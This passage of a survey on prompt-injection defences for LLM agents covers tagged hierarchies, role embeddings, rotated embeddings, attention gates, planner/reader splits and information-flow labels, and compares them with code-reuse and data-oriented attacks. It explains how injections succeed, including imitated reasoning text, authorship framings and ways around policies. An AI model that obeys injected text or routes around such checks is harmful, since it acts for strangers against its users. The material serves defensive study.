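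*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on a five-level hierarchy and penalizes more serious violations more heavily. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary training data also reinforce the ranking, because in recorded conversations the model nearly always follows its system prompt. Such training makes labelling errors more harmful. If the surrounding software mistakenly puts a stranger's text in a privileged tag, a well-trained model will give that text more influence than an untrained one would.

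### A role vector for every token

Wallace and colleagues had suggested giving each level of the hierarchy its own embeddings, and six months later Wu, Zhang and colleagues did so in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024). They saw that tags have a weakness unrelated to forgery, because they label only a few tokens at the edges of a message. In the middle of a long report, the nearest tag may be thousands of tokens away, and its effect may have faded.

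Their method, ISE, marks every token. The software assigns each token one of four roles (system, user, data or the model's own output), and the model adds a vector for that role to the token's usual embedding:

$$e_m \;=\; E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m] \;+\; E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m].$$

Here $x_m$ is the token at position $m$ and $h_m$ is its role. If embeddings had only two numbers, the word "send" might be (3, 1) and the vector for data (0.5, −0.5), so "send" in an invoice would become their sum, (3.5, 0.5). In a real model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, the four role vectors add 16,384 numbers to the billions already there. Fine-tuning sets their values along with the rest of the model. The sender can't change $h_m$ by typing something, because the software sets it based on where the text came from.

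On two benchmarks, Wu and colleagues found that ISE raised the share of attacks the model resisted by up to 15.75 and 18.68 percentage points on average. But *ASIDE*, which compared ISE with its own method, found that models with ISE did hardly better than models with ordinary tags on most of its tests of indirect injection. ISE may not have performed at its best in a competing paper's implementation, and *ASIDE* kept attacks out of the training data, whereas some of Wu and colleagues' training sets included them. Still, the disagreement suggests that labeling every token doesn't by itself make a model much safer.

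### Rotated embeddings

*ASIDE*, which *ASIDE*'s authors presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, replaces the learned offset with a fixed rotation. The software passes the model a list of zeros and ones alongside the tokens, with 1 for data. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For each data token, the model takes the numbers in the embedding two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

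$$(x_1, x_2)\;\mapsto\;(-x_2,\; x_1).$$

The pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). It keeps its length, since $3^2+1^2 = (-1)^2+3^2 = 10$, and is at a right angle to the original, since $3\times(-1)+1\times 3=0$. Because every pair is rotated in the same way, the whole embedding of "send" in an invoice is at a right angle to the embedding of "send" in the owner's request.

A rotation also preserves the angles and distances between embeddings. If "send" and "forward" have similar embeddings, their rotated versions are equally similar, so the model can reuse much of what it knows about language. Learning a second embedding for every word would double the embedding table and require huge amounts of text labelled as instruction or data, which ordinary web text doesn't provide. In tests of other angles on one model, Qwen3 8B, 90 degrees gave the best separation.

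To measure separation they used the *SEP score*, from earlier work by some of the same researchers. The test takes a task with its data and adds an unrelated instruction, called a probe, once to the instruction part and once to the data part. A model that separates the two should carry out the probe in the instruction part and ignore it in the data part. The score is

$$\text{SEP} \;=\; \frac{\text{probes carried out as instructions but not as data}}{\text{probes carried out as instructions}}.$$

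If a model carries out 600 of 1,000 probes when they are placed in the instruction part and ignores 450 of those 600 when they are placed in the data part, its score is 75%. The score excludes probes that the model fails to carry out as instructions, so a model that follows few instructions can still score well. Researchers therefore also report the share of all probes that the model carries out as instructions.

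*ASIDE* fine-tuned six open models on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that included no attacks. Their SEP scores exceeded those of the same models with special tags and an explanatory prompt by between 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) and 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). The Mistral result needs some caution because the share of instructions the model carried out fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. *ASIDE* attributes the drop to an unreliable test, since another measure of the model's usefulness rose slightly. The highest score for any model was 83.1%, so that model still obeyed about one in six probes placed in the data.

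The *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its goal, also fell, from an average of 45.6% to 28.1%. The tests used the same kinds of injection as the StruQ tests, placed at the end of the data. Results varied widely between models. The ASR fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B and from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. Since the training contained no attacks, the improvement can't come from memorising them. But the attacks were static, meaning they were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knows about the rotation may do better.

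*ASIDE* also tested whether the model might have learned to rotate the data embeddings back in its first few layers, which would leave it as vulnerable as an ordinary model. The test compared the internal vectors of the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B with those of the ordinary version on the same inputs. The similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, rose from about 0 to 0.8 by the eighth layer and then fell to about 0.7. For ISE it went above 0.9. So the network undoes part of the rotation but not all of it, and it undoes more of ISE's offset.

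They also looked for a direction in the model's internal space that is active when the model reads an instruction. With ordinary tags, 39% of the tokens in injected probes activated it, even though the probes were in the data. With rotation, 15% did. When they removed the rotation from only the injected tokens, the model obeyed the injections almost twice as often. This is the most direct evidence that the rotation itself protects the model, although the model still obeyed some injections with the rotation in place.

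### Attention gates

*Heads of Security* changes how strongly the model attends to untrusted text, rather than changing the embeddings. Each layer of a model has many *attention heads*, which compute separate weighted sums in parallel. Researchers have found heads that specialise, for instance in copying text or following instructions. Attention to an invoice is useful in a head that retrieves facts, but much less so in one that mainly follows instructions.

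A head first gives every token a score $s_j$. It then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. *Heads of Security* adds a term to the score before this step:

$$\tilde\alpha_j \;=\; \frac{e^{\,s_j+\log\sigma(g_j)}}{\sum_i e^{\,s_i+\log\sigma(g_i)}} \;=\; \frac{\sigma(g_j)\,e^{\,s_j}}{\sum_i \sigma(g_i)\,e^{\,s_i}}.$$

The number $g_j$ comes from training and depends on the token's trust label, not on the token itself. The function $\sigma$ turns it into a gate between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies the token's share by that gate, then scales the weights to add up to 1.

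Suppose a head gives equal scores to one trusted and one untrusted token, so that each would get a weight of 0.5. With a gate of 1 for the trusted token and 0.01 for the untrusted one, the weights become

$$\frac{1}{1+0.01}\approx 0.99 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.01}{1+0.01}\approx 0.01.$$

The logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6, so the gate has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the untrusted token's score. If the head had scored that token 4.6 higher, the split would be even again. A high enough score can therefore overcome the gate, whereas a no-execute bit stops code on a page from running, whatever the page contains.

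The software sorts tokens into three channels: trusted text, untrusted text and the template tokens that structure the conversation. Each attention head has nine gates, one for each pairing of the attending token's channel with the attended token's channel. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, which makes 46,080 gates. Training adjusts only these gates, using SecAlign's preference data and the DPO loss, whereas SecAlign adjusts 349 million parameters in the same model. *Heads of Security* argues that training so few parameters leaves the model little room to learn unintended habits from a narrow set of examples. The comparison supports this, since both defences were trained on the same data and only SecAlign had trouble with a series of tasks.

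Different attention heads need different gates. In one test, every head of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, had the same gate for untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with injections in the tool results, when this uniform gate was strong enough to reduce the attack success rate to 1.5%, the model completed 50.8% of its tasks under attack. With learned gates, it completed 59.6%, and the attack success rate was 1.1%.

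Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend to it more. To find out why, the researchers asked the model to summarise emails and point out any injected instructions. The undefended model flagged 11% of the injections. With only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text switched on, it flagged 28%, so those heads seem to help with detection. With all gates on, it flagged 3%. The fully gated model followed fewer injections than the undefended one (both rates were below 1%), but it was also much less likely to warn its user about an attack, which matters to developers who rely on the model to report suspicious emails.

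The gates also don't distinguish between texts in the same channel. If the firm's owner pastes an invoice into the chat instead of letting the assistant fetch it, the software will normally label it as user text. The invoice and the owner's request then get the same gate, which cancels out of the formula. The same applies to any attack that reaches the model through a source the developer has labelled as trusted.

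The model's own output is harder to label, and the designs disagree on how to do it. Wallace and colleagues ranked it below the user and above tools. ISE gives it a separate role. *Heads of Security* counts it as trusted and reports that the original *ASIDE* treated it as data. An agent has to act on its own plans, which is a reason to trust its output, but those plans may contain sentences copied from an invoice. If the output is trusted, the supplier's text gets a trusted label when the assistant reads back its own summary of the invoice.

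Something similar happens within a single step, because the labels belong to positions in the text and attention moves information between positions. Some attention heads must read the invoice for the assistant to add it up. What they read becomes part of the vector at a trusted position, and other heads then process it as trusted. Both the rotation and the gates rely on training to let the amount through and block an instruction.

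### Whether models follow the label

An outsider's inability to forge a label doesn't settle whether the model goes by it. For role tags, Ye and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, in work they presented at the ICML conference in 2026. They call the classifiers that read a model's internal state *role probes*. (These have nothing to do with the injected probes of the SEP test.)

Ye and colleagues trained the classifiers on passages of neutral web text, repeating each passage in the tags of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its reply. For any token, the classifiers give a probability for each role. The paper calls the probability for the user role *Userness*.

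They then used the classifiers on real conversations. In a short exchange about gardening, the classifiers gave GPT-OSS-20B's private reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, which marked everything as written by a user. Users' messages also kept a high Userness inside tool tags. The classifiers had learned to detect only the effect of tags, so style must produce much the same internal effect as a tag, and a stronger one when the two conflict.

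To test whether this matters for attacks, Ye and colleagues inserted text that imitated the model's private reasoning and argued for a forbidden action. When another model rewrote each passage to keep the argument but remove the typical style, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the probability that the text registered as reasoning fell from 79% to 29%. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones, which suggests that the models weren't evaluating the argument as they would an outsider's.

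To test indirect injection, they placed the same command to leak a file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied only the text around the command, using 212 framings that made different claims about who had written it. Across these attempts, the ASR rose from 2% at the lowest Userness to 70% at the highest. They could measure Userness before the model began its answer.

A framing could also make a command more persuasive without changing who seems to have written it, which might explain some of this pattern. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that, even among framings that all claimed to come from the user, those with higher Userness succeeded more often. They also conclude that today's models resist injections by memorising known attacks rather than by recognising who is speaking. That goes further than their data, since they applied the classifiers to four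 open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and a model could well do some of both.

They also tested only role tags. Their paper mentions ISE and *ASIDE* as related work but doesn't examine rotated embeddings, and *Heads of Security* appeared later. So the figures of 2% and 70% don't directly measure how models behave when labels are built into their embeddings or attention.

*Heads of Security* repeated part of the experiment on its own version of GPT-OSS-20B. With the gates, tool output registered as tool output much more reliably than in the undefended model, and injected commands had lower Userness. This suggests that a deeper label can reduce role confusion, but does not show that it eliminates it. The result covers only one model and comes from the team that designed the defence.

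The closest evidence on rotated embeddings is *ASIDE*'s classifier test. The researchers replaced the data in half of the examples with an instruction from elsewhere, so that the wording wouldn't reveal which part was which. With rotated embeddings, a classifier could still tell instruction from data perfectly in the first layer and nearly as well in later ones. But classifiers could also do this fairly reliably in models with ordinary tags, after a few layers. This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues' finding that style overrides tags.

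The two findings can both be true because the classifiers learned from different examples. *ASIDE* trained its classifiers on text whose wording and label disagreed, so they could pick out whatever trace the label leaves. Ye and colleagues trained theirs only on neutral text, so they picked up a signal that style can also produce. A model may therefore contain accurate information about where a text came from and still base its behaviour on the signal that style can imitate. If so, better labels alone won't solve the problem.

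In each of these designs, software can make the label unforgeable. StruQ's filter did so for tags in 2024, and an attacker who sends an email can't alter ISE's role numbers, *ASIDE*'s list of zeros and ones or the channels of *Heads of Security*. But whether the model obeys the label still depends on training. The rotation and the gates give training a clearer signal, and the static results suggest that this helps, but no component checks that the model has acted on it. The developer of the invoice assistant could guarantee that every invoice the assistant fetches reaches the model marked as data, but guaranteeing that the model never follows an instruction in an invoice would require enforcement outside the model.

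## Fixes outside the model: separated planning, data-flow labels and policy checks

The designs in this section put enforcement in the ordinary software that carries out the model's tool calls. Some check a call only against a list of approved actions, while others also track where every value in the call came from.

### Fixing the plan in advance

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so they describe six patterns for narrower agents and apply them to ten example applications.

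In the strictest pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to send customers a link to their last order or point them to the password settings. Text in the results can't influence the model, but the model also can't do tasks that require reading them, such as adding up invoices.

*Plan-then-execute* is more permissive. The model writes a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the software then refuses any call that isn't on the list. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A calendar entry planted by a stranger can't add a third call, but it can change what the email says.

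The strength of this protection depends on how much the plan fixes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injection could still make it use these commands to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. For the invoice assistant, a plan that says "send an email" achieves little unless it also fixes the recipient. The guarantee also depends on the user's request being harmless, since the plan comes from it, and on the software enforcing the plan.

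### A planner and a reader

A fixed plan still needs something to read the invoices. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

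Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the text as, say, VAR1. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and reports only that it is ready. The privileged model then issues a command to display VAR2, without ever having received the email's text. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

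The choice of actions is therefore safe even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model, as long as the controller never passes untrusted text to the privileged model and the user never pastes an attacker's text into a request. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and because one careless new feature could let untrusted text reach the privileged model.

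The pattern protects the planner but not the values it handles. If the firm's owner doesn't give the accountant's address, the planner might ask the quarantined model to find it in the mailbox. A hostile email could make that model return the attacker's address. The planner would then follow its plan exactly and send the total to whatever address the variable held. In 2025, Willison added a note that CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addressed a flaw in his proposal.

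### Labels that follow each value

CaMeL's planner writes a small program in a restricted form of Python. The system attaches *capabilities* to each value, which record its source and who may access it (Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*). Before every tool call, a policy for that tool checks these capabilities. An address extracted from an email keeps its capabilities wherever the program passes it, so the policy for sending email can reject it as a recipient.

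FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applies the same idea to an agent that plans as it goes. Each value has a trust label and a list of permitted readers. When software derives a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, it combines their labels:

$$\ell_z \;=\; \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y.$$

A result computed from two inputs is trusted only if both inputs are, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two.

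Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a language model used, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything the model saw. A single untrusted email in the planner's input would make all the planner's later decisions untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES stores such text in a variable, as Willison's controller does, but hides only the parts that would change the label. The planner can open a variable if it has to, but from then on its decisions count as untrusted.

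Two policies use these labels. The *trusted-action* policy allows a call only if the planner made the decision in a trusted context. The developer can also require particular arguments to be trusted. The *permitted-flow* policy allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it.

FIDES also accounts for how much information an answer can carry. If the planner's next step depends on whether any of three emails contains a meeting request, it can have a separate model answer yes or no. The answer is untrusted, but it carries only one bit, so the policy may let the planner read it and still create the event. An attacker could cause an unwanted meeting this way, but could not use that bit to send the planner a new instruction.

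### The invoice assistant, step by step

Suppose the developer builds the invoice assistant on FIDES. The owner types the accountant's address into the request, and two suppliers have sent invoices for €400 and €250.

| Value | What the planner sees | Trust label | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's request, with the accountant's address | The full text | Trusted | Anyone |
| The two invoice emails | Two variable names | Untrusted | The owner and the supplier who sent each one |
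| The amounts 400 and 250, which a model without tools extracts as numbers | Two variable names | Untrusted | The same as for each email |
| The total, 650, which a calculator tool computes | One variable name | Untrusted | The owner only |

The planner now proposes to send an email to the accountant with the total as its text. The software checks the call before running it. The planner has seen only the request and some variable names, so its decision is trusted, and so is the recipient's address. The policy allows the email's text to be untrusted, so the software replaces the variable name with 650 and sends the email.

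The permitted-flow policy alone would have blocked this email, even though the owner asked for it, because the accountant is not a permitted reader of the total. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can rely on the trusted-action policy instead, because a disclosure decided in a trusted context is presumably intentional.

Suppose one invoice contains an instruction to forward other correspondence to an outside address. The instruction may influence the model that reads the invoice, but that model has no tools and can return only a number. At worst, it returns a wrong amount, which the assistant would include in the total it sends. If the assistant had taken the accountant's address from an email instead of from the owner, the address would be untrusted and the check would block the call.

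A supplier's note that one bill replaces another is harder to handle. If the planner opens the emails to look for such notes, its context becomes untrusted and it can no longer send the total, even if every supplier is honest. The planner could instead have the reading model look at all the invoices together and leave out any that have been replaced, but then a hostile invoice could make the model leave out another supplier's bill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a pattern in which a separate model reads each document, so that a hostile document can affect only its own result. That would protect the other suppliers' bills, but no model would see both the old bill and its replacement.

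### What the guarantee depends on

Costa and colleagues prove a property called *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. It rules out direct flows of secret data to places an outsider can observe, but the outsider can still infer secrets from the agent's choice of actions. If the assistant emailed a supplier only when the firm was short of money, the supplier could learn something about its finances from the email's arrival. Preventing this too would mean banning almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret. The proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing.

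The guarantee holds only if the user's request, the planning model, its system message and the tool descriptions are all trustworthy, and if the developer gets the policy, the labels and the code that combines them right. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, think this places too much trust in the user's request, since an attacker can persuade someone to paste in a harmful prompt. They suggest screening requests for suspicious phrases, but such a filter can't reliably identify harmful prompts. They also warn that a company with hundreds of tools would have to keep hundreds of policies consistent.

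The tests of FIDES show how easily labels can go wrong. Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, whose 97 tasks came without trust labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. No developer has such a list of attacked fields in practice. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transactions' subject lines were hidden as untrusted, but their amounts were not, even though an outsider who can write a payment's subject line can usually choose its amount too. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without breaking any rule.

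### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, against an attacker who knew the agent's tools. Without a defence, 152 injections succeeded. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its policy checks switched off and to none with them on. The benchmark's scoring still counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting them. They did not count attacks that only changed a text, or actions that the policy allowed. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, although some may still have had an effect.

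The checks also stopped the agent from doing legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack (workplace chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden in variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

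The rates average 84%, 42% and 50% across the four areas. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which is hard to reconcile with the banking and Slack results. Their headline claim, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, uses the second row as the baseline, not the first.

Some of the loss came from the model handling variables poorly. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, and better models should reduce this part of the loss further. But many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and a better model can't fix that because the policy is meant to prevent exactly this behavior.

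For CaMeL, Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67% on the same benchmark.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Critics of these designs argue that much useful work resembles those banking tasks. AgentDojo may even understate the problem. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. To pay the bill in a named file, for example, an agent can plan to read the file and then send the money. A defence that never lets the agent depart from its first plan therefore looks better on AgentDojo than it would in practice. Costa and colleagues classed over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks as dependent on data, but they probably used a broader definition.

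Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Almost all of the ten defences they tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness. Because the researchers designed every task this way, the results don't show how common such tasks are. A survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), found that 34 of 41 published defences could not handle tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions in something it will read.

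*APEX* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma. When an agent has a good reason to depart from its plan, a fixed-plan system can either refuse, in which case the task fails, or judge the change during the task, using a context that the attacker may have shaped. *APEX* also points out that influence from data doesn't make an action unauthorised. If the user asks the agent to pay Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to look the number up, and the payment is still what the user wanted.

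A system can ask the user for approval, but people who see too many requests stop reading them. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

### Approvals, exceptions and narrower rules

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparison between defended and undefended agents is unfair. Agents in real use already ask for approval before consequential actions, but researchers have compared defended agents that may never ask with undefended agents that act as if someone had approved everything. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed only 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking. FIDES completed 50.1% without asking, because its labels let it act without approval unless a call failed a policy check.

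Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the labels and policies and can take them into account. It completed 59.1% of tasks without asking for approval. With another model, o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the benchmark) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, it stopped every attack and never needed approval. However, the WASP tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent can do without reading any untrusted text.

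Prudentia requires fewer approvals partly because it can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, an ordinary system would ask the user to approve ten actions, while Prudentia can ask once whether to trust the email's contents. The user is more likely to pay attention to one request than to ten. But if the user overlooks an eleventh item that an attacker has added, the agent will carry that out too. The tests can't show how often this would happen, because no users took part. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop harmful ones, and left the design of the approval screen to later work.

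*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that strict rules can prevent legitimate work and recommends controlled exceptions. A policy might let an agent follow technical documentation if its publisher has signed it. The signature shows who wrote the text but not whether it is safe, so the policy must still limit what the agent can do in response. For the invoice assistant, a rule could let a verified supplier withdraw only its own bills. The assistant could then act on the replacement note, and a hostile supplier could at most cancel its own invoice.

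More precise labels would also help. If everything a model writes inherits the labels of everything it has read, soon almost nothing is trusted. The paper suggests estimating which inputs affected an action, for instance by removing one and checking whether the action changes. But the estimate could be wrong, and an attacker could try to make it wrong, so the label would lose the certainty that made it useful.

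Someone also has to write the policy, and agents receive new tasks all the time. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change while the agent may already have untrusted text in its context. Starting with an empty context would be safe, but the agent would forget its earlier work. Existing systems usually rely on a language model to turn requests into policies, with no guarantee that the result matches what the user meant, so the system may strictly enforce a policy that is only a guess. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as unsolved, but argues that written policies are still an improvement because people can inspect and tighten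 them without allowing anything that was previously forbidden.

A policy can also leave the plan open and restrict only the values that reach sensitive tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) has the agent write programs in Haskell, a language that checks before a program runs that each operation will receive the right type of value. In the paper's example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may add only entries from a particular database. The function that writes to the file accepts only a special type of value, and only the function that queries the database can produce that type. The agent can read results, change its plan and start sub-agents, which must obey the same rule. An invoice assistant's send function could likewise accept only addresses from the owner's contact list. The assistant could then read every invoice in full and still be unable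 to write to a stranger. But a hostile invoice could affect anything else the assistant does, including which contact it writes to. The developer also has to trust the type checker and the functions that produce the special values.

Tests in more realistic settings have given mixed results. In *LivePI* (2026), a two-layer defence with seven custom policies reduced the attack success rate to 0% for an agent with access to email, firewall settings and cryptocurrency wallets. It hardly interfered with ordinary tasks, partly because the policies did not cover many of the tools those tasks used. *INFUSE* (2026) tested command-line agents with an imitation of CaMeL and an adaptation of Progent, which restricts the tools and resources an agent may use for a task. Neither clearly reduced the attack success rate, and Progent cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models with usefulness measurements.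 These results apply only to *INFUSE*'s own adaptations.

The result was probably poor because a command line gives the policy few distinct fields to check. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with clear meanings. An email tool, for example, has a separate recipient field that a policy can check. A single shell command can read files, contact a server and start other programs, so a rule that permits the command may permit all of these. The developer of the invoice assistant can give it a tool that only sends email, but a programming agent usually needs the command line.

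## Checking whether trusted parts can be misused

A reviewer can assume that the enforcer works perfectly, and then ask what an attacker could still do with the code, tools and data that the boundary allows. In the best-known example, attackers got past the no-execute bit without causing a hardware fault or reading a secret, while the circuit worked exactly as specified.

### Return-oriented programming

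An attacker who exploits a buffer overflow has to divert the program from its normal course and then make it do something harmful. The no-execute bit stopped attackers from running their own code, but they could still divert the program to any executable page.

Every program has such pages. Nearly all Unix programs load libc, the standard C library, which includes functions that can start other programs. In 1997 a security researcher known as Solar Designer suggested diverting a program into one of these functions, an approach now known as return-to-libc. According to *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007), people still thought the no-execute defence worthwhile because they believed that the attacker could only call whole functions one after another, without branching, and that library maintainers could remove the most dangerous functions.

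Shacham's own attack used fragments of two or three instructions, each fragment ending in a return instruction, rather than whole functions. A return makes the processor take the address of its next instruction from the stack, an area of memory for temporary values, so an attacker who controls the stack decides which fragment runs next. Shacham found enough fragments in one version of libc to carry out any computation, and called the technique *return-oriented programming*.

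Removing functions doesn't help much, because many of these fragments are accidental. Instructions on x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs, vary in length, and a processor that starts reading in the middle of one finds a different instruction. Shacham compares this to English printed without spaces, where "the address" contains the word "head". Fixed-length instructions don't prevent the attack either. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues built the same kind of attack on SPARC processors, whose instructions are all the same length.

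The no-execute bit worked as designed throughout, since every fragment the attacker ran came from a page marked as code. But the assumption that Roemer and colleagues describe, that keeping out malicious code also keeps out malicious computation, was false. The attacker could do anything the program had permission to do.

Roemer and colleagues also explain that an attacker on an ordinary computer did not need to build the whole attack from code fragments. Programs there can ask the operating system to make a page executable, so the attacker could reuse a few functions to make that request and then run injected code. Attackers had to do everything with fragments only on devices whose permissions cannot change, such as the iPhone and one model of voting machine.

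### Permanent code in a Harvard-design sensor

*Code Injection Attacks on Harvard-Architecture Devices* (Francillon and Castelluccia, 2008) describes injecting code by radio into the Micaz, a small wireless sensor, where the code stayed in place after a reset. The Micaz has separate program and data memories, and its program counter can reach only program memory. This should be a stronger defence than a permission bit, because no request can make data memory executable. The Micaz also accepts only packets with at most 28 bytes of content, so many people had believed that nobody could inject code into it.

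The attack used the sensors' update mechanism. Operators can't collect every sensor in the field to fix a bug, so each one contains a *bootloader*, a small program that installs new software. The processor has an instruction for writing to program memory, and only code in the bootloader's section can use it. Francillon and Castelluccia used return-oriented programming to run parts of the bootloader, which copied their data into program memory. The processor then treated that data as code, which gave the attacker full control of the sensor. A version of the attack that spread from sensor to sensor took up only about one kilobyte.

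The attack required a buffer overflow in the sensor's software and knowledge of what was in its program memory, which an attacker could get by capturing one of several identical sensors. Francillon and Castelluccia assumed that any remote update system authenticated new software before accepting it, but their attack bypassed that check by directly running the code that writes to program memory. The system therefore failed Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked.

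The attack would have failed on a pure Harvard machine, because changing its program requires physical access. Francillon and Castelluccia note that such processors are rare for that reason. Any device that can receive updates has a legitimate path into program memory, so the separation depends on how well that path is controlled.

Agents have similar paths. One was the memory feature in ChatGPT's Mac app, which let a stranger's document plant lasting instructions. Policies can have them too. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, has a language model write its rules and lets tool results prompt changes to them during a task. That helps when a task changes, but outside text can then influence the component meant to contain it.

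### Control-flow integrity and data-oriented attacks

Engineers responded to code reuse by restricting where a program may jump. *Control-flow integrity* (CFI) uses a map of the legitimate paths between pieces of code. Before the program jumps to an address it has computed or read from memory, a check confirms that the map allows the jump. Roemer and colleagues recommended CFI because, unlike the no-execute defence, it came with a proof that attackers could not hijack the program's path.

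A *shadow stack* is a narrower defence that guards only returns. It keeps a protected second copy of the return addresses and stops the program if a return doesn't match. In *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns*, Checkoway, Davi and colleagues built attacks for x86 and ARM processors from other instruction sequences that behave like a return, so a shadow stack must be combined with a check on other jumps.

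Even perfect CFI does not protect the values on which a program bases its decisions. *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks* (Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a remote login server. The server kept a variable that was zero until the user had given a correct password. A memory error let an attacker change it to a nonzero number, and the server then opened a session without a password. The program made only jumps its programmers had intended. Such attacks are called *data-oriented*.

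The login attack comes from earlier work by Chen, Xu and colleagues. In *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (2005), they attacked real file-transfer, login and web servers this way and did as much damage as attackers who hijacked the program's path. They changed settings, user identities, decision variables, and input that the program had already checked. For example, one file server briefly took on administrator rights for certain operations, then returned to the user's own rights by looking up the user's identity in memory. An attacker who changed that stored identity kept administrator rights and could read or replace any file.

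Chen and colleagues suspected that such attacks were rare only because hijacking a program was easier and required less knowledge of the particular software. They expected attackers to change methods once defences made hijacking hard. Later researchers developed the method much further. Cheng and colleagues describe *data-oriented programming*, which chains many small data changes into arbitrary computation and has extracted a server's private encryption key. They also report an attack that changed permissions in the page table to make the kernel's code writable, which undermined the kernel's CFI.

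Cheng and colleagues found that long chains can leave signs in a program's behaviour. When they reproduced the key theft, the server called one faulty function more than 180 times, which a monitoring system might notice. A change to a single login variable would be much harder to spot.

A more direct defense, *data-flow integrity*, checks that each value a program reads was written by a part of the program that is supposed to write it. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* argues that almost all these attacks, including hijacking, write data where the program isn't supposed to write it. The trust labels in FIDES and CaMeL apply a similar idea to agents. But Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, still considers the threat inadequately addressed. Checking who wrote a value also can't detect a false value from a source that was allowed to write it.

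### False data in agents

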